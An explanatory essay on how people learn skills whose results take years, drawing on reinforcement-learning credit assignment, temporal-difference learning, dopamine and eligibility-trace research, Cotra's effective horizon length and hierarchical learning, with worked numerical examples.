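# How People Learn Long-Horizon Skills from Intermediate and Self-Generated Feedback

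## Skills whose results take years, and what counts as feedback on them

Long-horizon skills, such as choosing scientific problems, setting a firm's strategy or building an organisation, are those whose results arrive years after the decisions behind them. Some people seem to become good at such work even though each sees only a handful of projects through to the end. Psychologists, neuroscientists, economists and computer scientists have studied how this might happen, and most of the proposed answers involve signals that arrive before the result, such as a mentor's criticism, an early sale, or the person's own opinion of half-finished work. The question also matters to forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI), because the cost of training a machine on long tasks depends on how much experience it needs to tell an improvement from a mistake.

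### Three people waiting for a result

A biologist deciding what her laboratory will work on may wait five to ten years for her final outcome, the result that defines success at the task. For her, that is a finding that holds up and that other people can build on. The experiments take several years, and other laboratories then have to reproduce the finding and put it to use. Long before that, she sees a pilot experiment work or fail, takes questions at a seminar, and reads the referees' reports on a first paper. She also has her own day-to-day sense of whether the problem is leading anywhere.

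A strategist who takes a manufacturer into a new country might wait three to seven years to learn whether the business there can cover its costs without help from head office. Sales figures and distributors' complaints start arriving within months. The early sales figures can mislead badly, because a launch discount raises first-year sales whether or not anyone wants the product at full price.

The manager's case is less clear, because people disagree about when a team has succeeded. Suppose the final outcome is a team that still does good work after the manager who built it has left. That might take four years to observe, and the manager may never hear how things went. In the meantime, the manager gets feedback from deadlines, resignations, the tone of meetings and a superior's annual review.

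These delays and the arithmetic that follows are rough illustrations. A forty-year career of consecutive five-year projects produces 40 ÷ 5 = 8 final outcomes. The eighth arrives at retirement, so only seven can inform a later project. If the same person gets one piece of feedback a week for 48 weeks a year, they receive 40 × 48 = 1,920 pieces over their career, or 240 for every final outcome. In real careers, projects overlap, and people also see what happens to their colleagues' projects.

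Eight projects are still very few to learn from. Suppose the strategist changes one habit, and the change raises the chance that a project succeeds from 50 to 60 per cent, a large improvement. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the strategist would need nearly 400 projects run the old way and nearly 400 run the new way. At five years each, one after another, they would take almost 4,000 years. Weekly feedback is more plentiful, but 240 comments on a single project are far from 240 independent pieces of evidence, because all of them may be wrong if the project rests on a mistaken assumption that everyone around it shares.

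### Reward and credit assignment

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning by trial and error. In the standard set-up, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lay out, a learner observes its situation, takes an action, and may then receive a reward, a number that scores what has just happened. The learner's goal is a rule of behaviour that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible. Researchers call the sum from a given moment to the end of the task the return, and they usually give later rewards less weight:

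return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. If only the final outcome counts, every term in the biologist's sum is zero except the last, so she receives one number as feedback on hundreds of decisions.

Credit assignment is working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a result. Pignatelli and colleagues treat it as the problem of learning how much an action influences an outcome "from a finite amount of experience", which is hard because that experience is limited. Feedback on most real problems is late and noisy and contains little information about causes, so a learner has trouble telling a lucky result from one produced by good decisions. *SpikeCredit* (2026), a paper on training agents that rarely receive rewards, describes the same ambiguity, in which many different step-by-step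 explanations fit one final result.

In a toy problem from the survey, an agent chooses between two actions at every step and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches a particular square. The first choice alone determines whether it gets there, so an agent that shared the credit evenly across a winning run would reinforce later choices that had no effect. The biologist can be in much the same position. Five years of careful technique will not save her project if nobody could have answered its question with current instruments, while a project with a well-chosen question may survive a careless year. She cannot tell from the result alone how much was due to her choice of question and how much to her technique.

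*The Credit Assignment Problem*, an online essay, extends the problem beyond individual learners to economic policy, where people argue over whether a higher minimum wage reduced employment, and to the question of how a firm should pay its staff.

### Feedback before the final outcome

The nominal horizon of an action is the time from that action to the final outcome the person hopes it will bring about. It differs between actions within one project. It may be eight years when the biologist chooses her question and two when she revises the last figure of the last paper.

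Intermediate feedback is any signal about the quality of work that arrives before the final outcome. Much of it comes from outside, such as a referee's report, a lost customer or a resignation. Self-generated feedback is the intermediate feedback that learners produce by judging their own work. A biologist who rereads her draft and finds a hole in its central argument has generated feedback herself, though a colleague could have pointed out the same hole. The source matters because a person's errors of judgement tend to be related. A strategist who overrated a market when choosing it is likely to overrate the first year's sales as well, whereas a sceptical colleague may not.

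Intermediate and self-generated feedback are hard to separate in practice. A pilot experiment gives a biologist an external measurement, but she has to decide whether it is encouraging. Her expectation of success often changes as a result, and that change (technically, a prediction error) can itself serve as feedback while the final outcome is still years away.

Intermediate feedback also differs from reward in the strict sense, which defines what the learner is trying to achieve. An accepted paper or a good quarter is only evidence of whether the learner is on course to achieve it.

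Long projects often produce feedback before they end because people carry them out in stages. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an essay by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses Facebook as its example. Mark Zuckerberg built the company over some twenty years, but he worked on one stage at a time, programming the website, raising capital and hiring employees, with perhaps a vague sketch of the whole in mind. A founder can learn within days from a website crash or an investor's refusal, although neither shows whether the company will last.

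### Task length, delay and the experience needed to learn

The word "horizon" invites confusion, because people use it for at least three different quantities.

One measure of a long-horizon task is how long it takes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a "time horizon" for each system, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the system can complete at a given success rate. But Garg (2026), in *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work*, asks whether a sixteen-hour horizon refers to how long an agent runs, how much work it completes or how hard that work is.

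How long a result takes to arrive is separate from how long the work takes. A forester can spend an afternoon choosing which species to plant and wait forty years to find out whether the choice was right. A proofreader can spend six weeks on one manuscript, but an editor could check any page of it the day it was proofread.

A learner may need a lot of experience even when each result comes quickly. A poker player learns the result of a hand within minutes, but luck affects each hand so much that the player may need thousands of hands to find out whether a change in style made money.

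Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, named this quantity the effective horizon length of a learning problem. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution.) The effective horizon length is the average amount of data needed to tell, to a chosen standard of confidence, whether a small change to a model has made its performance better or worse. For people, the equivalent is how much experience they need to tell whether a change in their behaviour helped or hurt.

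Cotra measured the effective horizon in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the amount of experience a person would have in a second, regardless of the machine's speed. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, an explainer on the forecast, points out that a person reads three or four words of ordinary prose in that time. A language model that gets through 3,000 words in one actual second has therefore had roughly a thousand subjective seconds of experience. For a system that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, the effective horizon might be no longer than the sentence. Faster hardware lets such a system learn sooner but doesn't change how much experience it needs.

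In the passage that defines the term, which AI Futures Project quotes at length, Cotra lists several things that can lengthen an effective horizon. All of them have counterparts in a career:

- True measures of success may be sparse. The biologist gets eight in forty years.
- Substitute measures may be noisy or biased. More data will average out noise, but it does nothing for bias. If every launch comes with a discount, ten launches will mislead the strategist as thoroughly as one.
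- The consequences of a single action may take a long time to play out.
- Those consequences may depend heavily on chance, as in poker.
- Some situations may be very rare and very important. A manager might face one serious fraud in twenty years, and the ordinary weeks in between offer almost no practice at handling it.

Effective horizon length matters for AI because Cotra's model estimates the computation needed to train a system as F × H × KP^α. F is the computation the system performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length, and KP^α is the number of horizons' worth of data needed to train a system with P adjustable parameters. Training computation is therefore proportional to H. If nothing else changes, lengthening the effective horizon from one subjective second to one subjective year multiplies the computation by about 30 million.

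*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) provides some experimental support for a relationship of this kind, from a deliberately artificial task. Programs learned to label handwritten digits and received a reward immediately after each correct answer, so the task itself involved no delay. The experimenters then set the learning algorithm to spread the credit for each reward back over earlier answers as well, across a span that they varied from 1 step to 256. The number of attempts a program needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the span. The fixed amount is the number of attempts needed to learn to read digits when the credit goes to the right answer. The rest are the extra attempts needed because the credit is also spread over answers that didn't earn the reward.

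This isolates one ingredient of Cotra's quantity and leaves out sparse rewards and noise. It also leaves out the effect of earlier choices on later ones, which dominates most careers. Each digit was independent of the one before, whereas the biologist's choice in March determines what she can try in June. The strict proportionality in Cotra's formula requires the fixed amount to become negligible, and Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether this ever happens in realistic tasks. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) goes further, arguing that formulas predicting performance from the scale of training do not exist for arbitrary environments. Estimating H for a real task is harder still. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* observes that even world-class teams have probably got related measurements wrong, and Cotra considered everything from one subjective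 second to several subjective years plausible.

An effective horizon can be longer or shorter than the nominal one. If the strategist could learn only from final outcomes, it would take hundreds of five-year projects to tell whether the new habit helped, and the effective horizon would be millennia. The effective horizon might be only a few days if a mentor could look at a week's work and correctly say that the habit was an improvement. The project takes five years in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to the evaluator, which is the source of judgements about unfinished work. The evaluator can be a mentor, an early milestone, a learned expectation or the strategist's own standards.

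Anyone can offer an opinion in the first week, but it shortens the effective horizon only if it accurately predicts a result that is still years away. A mentor may have learned to make such judgements by living through several final outcomes, in which case the pupil benefits from experience that took the mentor years to gain. It is less obvious how a young researcher acquires their own feel for promising problems, or why anyone should trust it.

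## How expected success teaches before success arrives

Computer scientists have an exact account of how a learner can develop a sense of which projects will succeed. The learner keeps an estimate of how well things will turn out and treats each change in the estimate as feedback, so a biologist can learn from a pilot experiment years before anyone builds on her finding. Richard Sutton developed the method in his doctoral thesis under Andrew Barto and called it temporal-difference (TD) learning. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a Communications of the ACM interview with both men, Barto traces the method to theories of animal learning "where predictors of reward act as reward themselves".

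### The value function and its error

A value function is a learned estimate of the return a learner can expect from its present situation. Suppose a project gives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and delay does not reduce the value of a reward (γ = 1). The value V of a stage is then the learner's estimate of the chance of success from that stage.

Each time the learner moves from one stage to the next, it computes a prediction error:

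δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is any reward that arrived during the step. If things now look better than they did a moment ago, δ is positive. The learner then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. With α = 0.5 it goes halfway.

Neither line requires the final outcome. The learner corrects one guess with a slightly later guess, which helps only if the later guess is based on better information. At the last stage nothing comes next, so V(next) is zero and r is the actual result. A learner that starts knowing nothing gets all its accuracy from that last stage.

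For example, a biologist's projects might have three stages (idea, pilot and paper) and always end in success. The stages' values all start at 0, α is 0.5, and she updates the values in order. In her first project, moving from idea to pilot produces an error of 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, and so does moving from pilot to paper. When the project succeeds, the error is δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of having a paper rises to 0.5. In her second project, she moves from a pilot valued at 0 to a paper valued at 0.5, so the pilot's value rises before the project ends.

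| Projects completed | V(idea) | V(pilot) | V(paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Credit moves back one stage per project, so if each project takes five years, she learns nothing about the value of her ideas in the first ten years. With ten stages instead of three, the first stage's value would stay at zero until the tenth project, and a forty-year career is too short for ten projects. Even in the three-stage version, seven successes in a row raise the value of an idea only to 0.77.

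### A learner who already has good values

Now suppose the biologist has accurate values from the start. An idea is worth 0.3, a successful pilot 0.6 and a failed pilot 0.1. If the pilot succeeds, δ = 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3, and if it fails, δ = 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. On the day the pilot ends, she can adjust her opinion of that kind of idea and the habits that led her to it.

These numbers are consistent only if pilots succeed 40 per cent of the time, since 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. The average surprise is then 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0. Any set of values can be usefully checked by whether the surprises average to zero. If a researcher's projects keep turning out worse than expected at the same stage, the researcher's value for the stage before is too high.

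Learning from pilots can take much less time than learning from final outcomes. Suppose a new habit raises the share of successful pilots from 40 to 50 per cent and changes nothing else, so that final success rises from 30 to 35 per cent. By the statistical standard used in the strategist's example, detecting the improvement from final outcomes would take about 1,370 projects with each habit. Detecting it from pilots would take about 385 with each, because later luck doesn't affect pilot results. If a pilot takes six months and a whole project five years, the combined duration falls from roughly 13,700 years of projects to 385 years of pilots.

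That is a reduction of about 36 times, but it is still several careers too long. The learner needs either many informative changes of expectation within each project, instead of a single checkpoint, or a bigger effect to detect. The calculation also assumes that a successful pilot is still as good a sign of eventual success as it was before. If the new habit is to run easier pilots, more of them will succeed, but the stored value of 0.6 will be wrong and each success will wrongly reinforce the habit.

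When γ = 1, the prediction errors over a whole project add up to the final reward minus the value of the idea, because the intermediate values cancel. If the pilot succeeds and the project then fails, the biologist gets +0.3 followed by −0.6, a total of −0.3, exactly as if she had gone straight from idea to failure. A value function spreads the feedback over time, which helps her see where things went wrong, but it can't add information about the outcome that wasn't already in the values.

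### What dopamine neurons do

Barto and Sutton designed the algorithm before anyone had the data that later tied it to the brain. Wolfram Schultz collected those data by recording single neurons in the midbrains of monkeys that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that the firing of these neurons resembles δ.

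*The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* summarises the classic pattern of dopamine firing. Dopamine neurons normally fire about four or five times a second. An unexpected reward makes them fire faster. Once the animal has learned that a cue comes before the reward, the burst follows the cue, and the reward produces no increase. If the experimenter withholds the reward, firing drops below the usual rate. The formula gives the same three results. Before learning, a reward of 1 arrives when V is 0, so δ = 1. After learning, the cue raises V from 0 to 1, so δ = 1 at the cue and δ = 1 − 1 = 0 at the reward. If the reward fails to come, δ = 0 − 1 = −1.

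Later work compared dopamine responses with the temporal-difference (TD) error more quantitatively. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that responses to a cue grow with both the probability and the size of the reward, and that two cues with the same expected value produce the same response. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multi-step task in which the expected total of future rewards was highest midway through. The monkeys' dopamine responses followed the TD error throughout the task.

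These are correlations, but experimenters can also switch dopamine neurons on with light. Mice will poke their noses into a hole or press a lever to get this stimulation, and some kept pressing even when they also got a shock to the feet, as *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reports. So a burst of dopamine can reinforce behaviour without any natural reward. In songbirds, dopamine neurons also respond to errors in the bird's own song.

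A more specific prediction from the table above is that the error should move backwards in time as learning proceeds. For years nobody observed this. Dopamine responses seemed to shrink at the reward and grow at the cue, with no response moving between them. *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses* (Amo, Matias and colleagues, 2022) finally reported the shift in mice, both in the activity of dopamine cells and in dopamine release in the ventral striatum, one of the main areas those cells supply.

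An earlier version of the paper, *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning* (Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2020), gives the details. The researchers gave untrained mice an odour followed by water, lengthened the delay between the two, and measured dopamine with a fluorescent sensor. Early in training, activity rose late in the delay. The peak then moved towards the odour in every animal, by about 4 milliseconds per trial, or one second in some 250 trials. When an odour that had previously led to nothing began to predict water, trained mice learned faster and the peak moved faster too. The sensor's slowness may have helped reveal the shift, because it adds up small bumps of activity that a sharper recording could miss. In simulations, blurring alone did not produce a shift when the underlying learning rule had none.

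Other results fit TD learning less well. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* reports that in the ventral striatum of mice, the dopamine response to an expected reward fell within a single session, while the response to the cue took weeks to build up. In a simple TD model, the two change together. In *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency*, mice pressed a lever and waited five seconds for a reward, and after six days their dopamine still rose only once the reward had arrived. The absence of a visible shift in dopamine from the reward to earlier cues or actions doesn't rule out TD learning, which can work without one depending on how the learner represents the time between events, though that flexibility makes the theory harder to refute.

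The pattern extends beyond mice and monkeys. *Multi-timescale learning signals in Drosophila dopaminergic neurons* (2026) found that when fruit flies learned to expect something unpleasant, certain dopamine neurons moved their response from the event to the cue. The same neurons also showed slower changes that built up across trials as the flies learned. For people, the evidence is mostly indirect. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* found that an electrical signal at the scalp, which appears about a quarter to a third of a second after good news, moves from feedback to predictive cues, with timing that agrees with direct recordings from the human midbrain.

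### Neurons with different horizons

With a single discount factor, a small reward soon and a large one much later can have the same value, so a planner can't tell them apart from the value alone. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, asked whether dopamine neurons avoid this problem by discounting at different rates.

Suppose a reward of 10 lies three steps away. Its value is 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 for a neuron with γ = 0.9 and 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25 for one with γ = 0.5. The ratio of these values is (0.9/0.5)³ = 1.8³, or about 5.83. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the reward, so it gives the delay, and either value then gives the size. The ratio also holds before the estimates reach their proper levels, provided that both started from the same place and learn at the same speed.

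Masset and colleagues first tested the idea in simulation. In a maze where one choice brought a reward soon and another much later, a program with a single discount factor chose well 83 per cent of the time after limited experience, while a program with two did so 94 per cent of the time. They then recorded dopamine neurons in mice during two tasks. Individual neurons discounted at different rates, and a neuron that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in the other, which suggests that the rate is a property of the cell. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that horizons in rats also differ by region, and are longest in the ventral striatum and shortest in the dorsolateral striatum.

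What counts as a long delay depends on how steeply future rewards are discounted. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) estimated a discount factor of 0.53 per second in mice and compared it with 0.56 from Masset's recordings and about 0.9 from another laboratory. At 0.53, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 0.2 per cent of its full value, as does a reward one minute away at 0.9. For a reward ten years away to keep half its value, the factor per second would have to be only about two billionths below 1.

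### Does dopamine carry the error at all?

Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed a different account. In TD learning the animal looks forward from a cue and predicts. In theirs, a reward prompts the animal to look back and learn what tends to come before it. The model, which they call ANCCR, then converts the backward association into a forward one with Bayes' rule:

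p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Say a tone sounds 20 times an hour, rewards come 10 times an hour, and, looking back, 9 of the 10 rewards had a tone before them. Multiplying 0.9 by 10/20, the ratio of rewards to tones, gives 0.45, the share of tones followed by a reward. On this view, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In one supporting experiment, mice received sugar water at random times with no cue. Their dopamine response grew over repeated deliveries, although the rewards had not become more surprising.

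The most striking support so far comes from an experiment on how fast mice learn. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone and delivered sugar water about a second later. One group had 50 trials a day, a minute apart, and the other had six, ten minutes apart. Mice trained at one-minute intervals needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation, while those trained at ten-minute intervals needed 8.8, so both groups took about an hour and a half of training. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials respectively. Trial-based theories, including TD, would normally predict that the group with more trials a day would learn sooner.

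The rule held across gaps from 30 seconds to ten minutes. Burke and colleagues ruled out fatigue and overnight rest as explanations, because mice given six trials a day at one-minute gaps did not learn faster. Leaving those mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes made no difference either. When only half of the tones led to a reward, the mice needed half as many rewards to learn, which suggests that learning depends on the gap between rewards rather than the gap between tones. ANCCR predicts all of these results because it updates when rewards arrive. TD can come close if someone builds the rule in by hand, but the rule doesn't follow from the algorithm itself.

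The experiment doesn't support the idea that someone who sees one result every five years in their career learns a great deal from each. Proportionality no longer held even at gaps of an hour, where mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3. More importantly, the biologist's results are late as well as rare, whereas in Burke's experiment the tone always came about a second before the reward.

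Defenders of TD learning have replied in two ways, the first of which concerns extra rewards. If experimenters pair an odour with a reward and then add rewards between trials without warning, mice lick less at the odour and their dopamine response to it falls. If a different cue announces the extra rewards, neither changes. TD models reproduce this result if they assign a value to the time between trials, but ANCCR does not. Unannounced rewards make waiting more valuable, so the odour brings a smaller improvement.

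The second reply is based on the circuit's wiring. Campbell and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the striatum that seem to represent value, in mice with no relevant training, and measured the dopamine that followed. If the circuit computes a TD error, dopamine should jump when the activity starts and dip when it stops. In between, it should stay slightly below its resting level, because with a constant value and no reward δ = γV − V, which is negative whenever γ is less than 1. They observed all three effects. In a separate experiment, pairing an odour with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres gradually produced a response to the odour and a dip when the stimulation was omitted, though each was only about 5 per cent as large as the response to unexpected water.

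This is good evidence that the brain has circuitry for subtracting one moment's value from the next, but it doesn't show that animals rely on that circuitry alone. Campbell and colleagues say that natural behaviour draws on other circuits too. Burke and colleagues found that the dopamine dip after a missing reward appeared only after 107 omissions, long after the response to the cue, which had emerged by 25. In a standard TD model, the two should develop together. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* argues instead that dopamine sets how much an animal learns from each experience and that the error comes from elsewhere. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025) reviews signs that the signal carries information about more than value.

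For long tasks, the two main accounts differ most in how the learner first connects early decisions to success. Under pure TD learning, credit moves back one step per repetition. Retrospective learning could link an early decision to a success in a single step, if the learner still remembers the decision. In both accounts, a cue comes to produce a response before the reward arrives, and that response depends on past rewards.

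A third way to learn values is to infer them without living through every step. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) measured dopamine in rats foraging in a maze whose rewards and paths changed. Some values spread step by step along the path a rat had just run, as in the table. Others changed throughout the maze, including in places the rat had not just visited, as though the rat had used an internal map to work out the effects of what it had learned. A biologist does something similar when she hears that a rival's instrument has failed and immediately lowers her expectations for three of her own ideas.

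### Eligibility traces

Credit could reach earlier steps faster if the learner kept a record of what it had recently done. In the brain, this record could be an eligibility trace, a temporary chemical mark at a synapse (a connection between neurons) that has just been active. The mark doesn't change the strength of the connection by itself, but if a signal such as dopamine arrives before the mark fades, the connection becomes stronger or weaker.

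In TD learning, each stage has a trace e that starts at 1 and shrinks by a fixed proportion with every later step. The update becomes V ← V + αδe. Suppose the trace halves at each step. When the biologist's first project succeeds, the traces are 0.25 for the idea, 0.5 for the pilot and 1 for the paper. With δ = 1 and α = 0.5, the values become 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. She has learned something about all three stages from one project, whereas the simple rule updated only the last. However, everything else she did along the way also has a trace, and the most recent activity gets the most credit whether or not it mattered.

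Eligibility traces in the brain are short. *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces* (Raharison Ralambomihanta, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) collects measurements showing that connections change most when the signal follows the activity by 120 milliseconds in the cerebellum and by two seconds in the striatum. The longest reported effects last minutes. Behaviour seems to have similar limits. *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens* found that mice connected a cue with a reward only within a limited time window, whereas TD learning alone would let them bridge any gap given enough trials.

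An ordinary trace is strongest for whatever happened last, which is awkward if the relevant activity took place ten seconds ago and the animal has been busy since. Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues therefore modelled a cascade, in which one chemical reaction sets off the next. The mark at the end of the chain starts weak, peaks after a delay T and then fades. With n reactions its strength after time t is proportional to

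tⁿ⁻¹e^(−αt), with α = (n − 1)/T

where α is now the rate of decay. More reactions give a narrower peak.

They tested it by training artificial networks on a stream of images, one every 200 milliseconds, and delaying the feedback on each. On handwritten digits, ordinary traces worked with a delay of two seconds, or ten images, but failed at four seconds. Cascades kept accuracy high with delays of up to ten seconds. Colour photographs were harder, and ordinary traces lost accuracy at every delay tested. In a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders, where each action affects what comes next, cascades scored at most half as much as a perfect memory, even at the shortest delay.

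The simulations also covered delays of two minutes per layer of the network. To make these work with images, the experimenters limited the traces to the 1.25 per cent of examples on which the network had done worst. This is a clue about human learning, because a person looking back over a project also remembers a few surprising moments and very little of the routine in between.

Cascades would not work over the length of a career, however, because the peak widens in proportion to the delay. With ten reactions, its standard deviation is about 35 per cent of the delay, so a trace tuned to five years would spread credit over 21 months on either side. The trace would also have to be tuned in advance to five years, and projects vary in length. If people do connect a success with a decision from years earlier, they almost certainly do so through memory and reasoning.

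### Sutton's startup argument

Sutton thinks the basic method scales to careers. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how anyone could learn to build a company when the reward might come once in ten years. Sutton compared this to chess, where a player wants to win but can learn from capturing a piece. The capture raises the player's estimated chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move. A founder who makes progress likewise thinks "I'm more likely to achieve the long-term goal", and the thought rewards the steps that led to that progress.

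The recordings do not rule this out, even though they cover seconds to minutes and come mostly from animals. An error signal compares two neighbouring moments. A founder opens an email, reads that a large customer has signed, and within a second or two expects more from the company than before. A circuit with a short memory could make that comparison if other parts of the brain supplied estimates of the company's prospects before and after the email. The steep discounting in mice is a bigger obstacle. A payoff ten years away would have almost no weight if the brain discounted it second by second, so a human value function for startups must discount over larger steps, such as stages of the business, or get its estimates some other way. The human brain produces error signals when someone reaches or loses a subgoal, but those experiments also last minutes.

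Founders have far fewer results of their own to learn from than chess players do. A keen player has finished thousands of games, and each result corrected the values the player gave to the positions along the way. Most founders have finished one company or none. If they learned only from their own results, they would be in the first row or two of the table, where a successful pilot has no value and getting from idea to pilot produces no prediction error. So if a first-time founder feels encouraged after a successful pilot, the value they place on it must come from something other than their own exits.

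Those values may also be wrong. Suppose a founder puts the chance of success at 5 per cent, then raises it to 15 per cent after a flattering newspaper profile. The error of +0.10 reinforces whatever produced the profile. If press coverage has nothing to do with survival, later negative errors will have to cancel the increase, but they may not come until the company runs out of money years later. The correction will then apply mainly to what the founder believed and did in the last few months.

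Patel raised a related worry, that reward carries too little information to teach someone everything a job requires. Sutton replied by describing his standard design for a learning agent, which has four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function, a sense of the current situation, and a model of what each action would lead to. The agent learns the model from everything it observes, and reward is only a small part of that. A founder with a decent model of customers and cash flow could work out that losing the largest account is bad without having gone bankrupt.

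That makes the startup claim more believable and changes what it depends on. TD learning explains how someone who already has an expectation can learn from news the same day it arrives. For a first-time founder, nearly all of that expectation has to come from the model, from other people's companies, or from whatever the founder brought to the job.

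## How people assign credit across months and years

Eligibility traces fade within minutes, and a prediction error compares two neighbouring moments. Yet a strategist who learns that a product has failed can blame a distribution contract signed two years earlier. The strategist remembers signing it, has some idea how distributors affect sales, and can reread the contract. This information doesn't fade on a fixed schedule as a chemical trace does, though people can forget it, distort it or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

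### Subgoals and reusable routines

A subgoal gives the learner something to achieve sooner. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a learner can choose a whole routine, such as getting a new instrument to work, as well as single actions. During the routine, the learner keeps a second value function that predicts success at the subgoal. Reaching the subgoal brings a pseudo-reward, which is used to learn the routine but doesn't count towards the overall goal.

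The second value function lets the learner judge how well a step was done separately from whether it was worth doing. Suppose the biologist builds a precise instrument and then finds that her question has no interesting answer. If she has only one value function, the disappointment can lower her opinion of all the work that led to it, including her engineering. The second value function lets her still rate the engineering highly and use it in her next project.

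Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this second kind of error in the brain. Volunteers used a joystick to steer a truck to a package and then to a house. On some trials, the package jumped to a new position while the truck was on its way to it. The new position was farther from the truck but did not lengthen the whole route from truck to package to house, so the jump set back the subgoal of reaching the package without affecting the delivery.

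In their model, a goal n steps away has a value of 0.9ⁿ. Suppose the route to the house through the package is ten steps long, and the package jumps from four steps away to seven without changing the route's length. The value of the delivery stays at 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, but the value of reaching the package falls from 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 to 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. This produces an error of −0.18, which an ordinary value function would not produce.

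In nine volunteers, these jumps made the electrical signal at the scalp more negative than did jumps that changed neither distance. Ordinary bad news has a similar effect. In brain scans of 30 more people, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose with the size of the setback. An ordinary value function could explain all this if people simply enjoyed picking up packages. To test that possibility, the experimenters let another 22 people choose between two packages. They strongly preferred the shorter total route, and the distance to the package had no detectable effect on their choices.

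In a later paper, *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues tested jumps that brought the package closer, and activity in much the same region rose again. A signal that reinforces good steps and discourages bad ones should move in opposite directions for good and bad news. Because this one rose for both, it looks more like surprise, which might determine how much a person learns from an event. When jumps changed the distances to both the package and the house, activity in the region tracked only the distance to the house. The researchers suggest that people attend to one level at a time, although the experiment may also have been too small to detect the subgoal signal.

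These experiments show that people register progress towards a subgoal, but they don't show that people learn from it, because a delivery took about twenty seconds and the participants already knew how to do the task.

People also have to learn their routines. Li and Collins (2025), in *An algorithmic account for how humans efficiently learn, transfer, and compose hierarchically*, studied how 1,026 students did this over a total of more than a million choices. On each trial, a student unlocked an outer treasure chest, gold or silver, and then an inner one, red or blue, by trying keys until one worked. The right key for the inner chest depended on the colours of both chests, and the rule changed without warning from one block of trials to the next.

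The students began with rules that were too simple. Most of their early mistakes came from ignoring one of the chests, usually the outer one. The best-fitting model starts with these simple rules and shifts towards the full rule over as many as 100 trials. Students could also recombine what they had learned. They made fewer errors on a new rule built from old pieces than on one with new pieces, though the difference was clear against only one of the two comparison groups.

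Reusable routines matter for long projects because credit for a routine can build up across projects with different aims. A biologist who has learned to run a collaboration can use that skill in her next five-year project. But Li and Collins gave their students the right answer within seconds every time. A manager who starts with one rule for all missed deadlines may see too few teams through to the end to refine that rule.

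Routines also reduce how often people have to think about the long term. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* describes psychologist William James's proposal that people deliberate only occasionally, mainly to choose a habitual routine and start it.

### Memory and replay

Even a few seconds' delay changes how the brain learns from feedback. In *Feedback timing modulates brain systems for learning in humans*, Foerde and Shohamy (2011) tested people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs the striatum. These patients had trouble learning from immediate feedback but not from feedback that came a few seconds later. Brain scans of healthy people showed activity in the striatum when they learned from immediate feedback and in the hippocampus, which is essential for remembering events, when the feedback was delayed. Participants also remembered events better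 when the feedback on them was delayed.

*The Role of the N170 in Linking Stimuli to Feedback* reports the opposite pattern in patients with amnesia, presumably caused by damage in and around the hippocampus. They can learn from immediate feedback but struggle when it is delayed. Together, the two groups of patients provide better evidence than the scans. Each group can learn from the kind of feedback that the other can't, so the results can't be due to one kind simply being harder to learn from.

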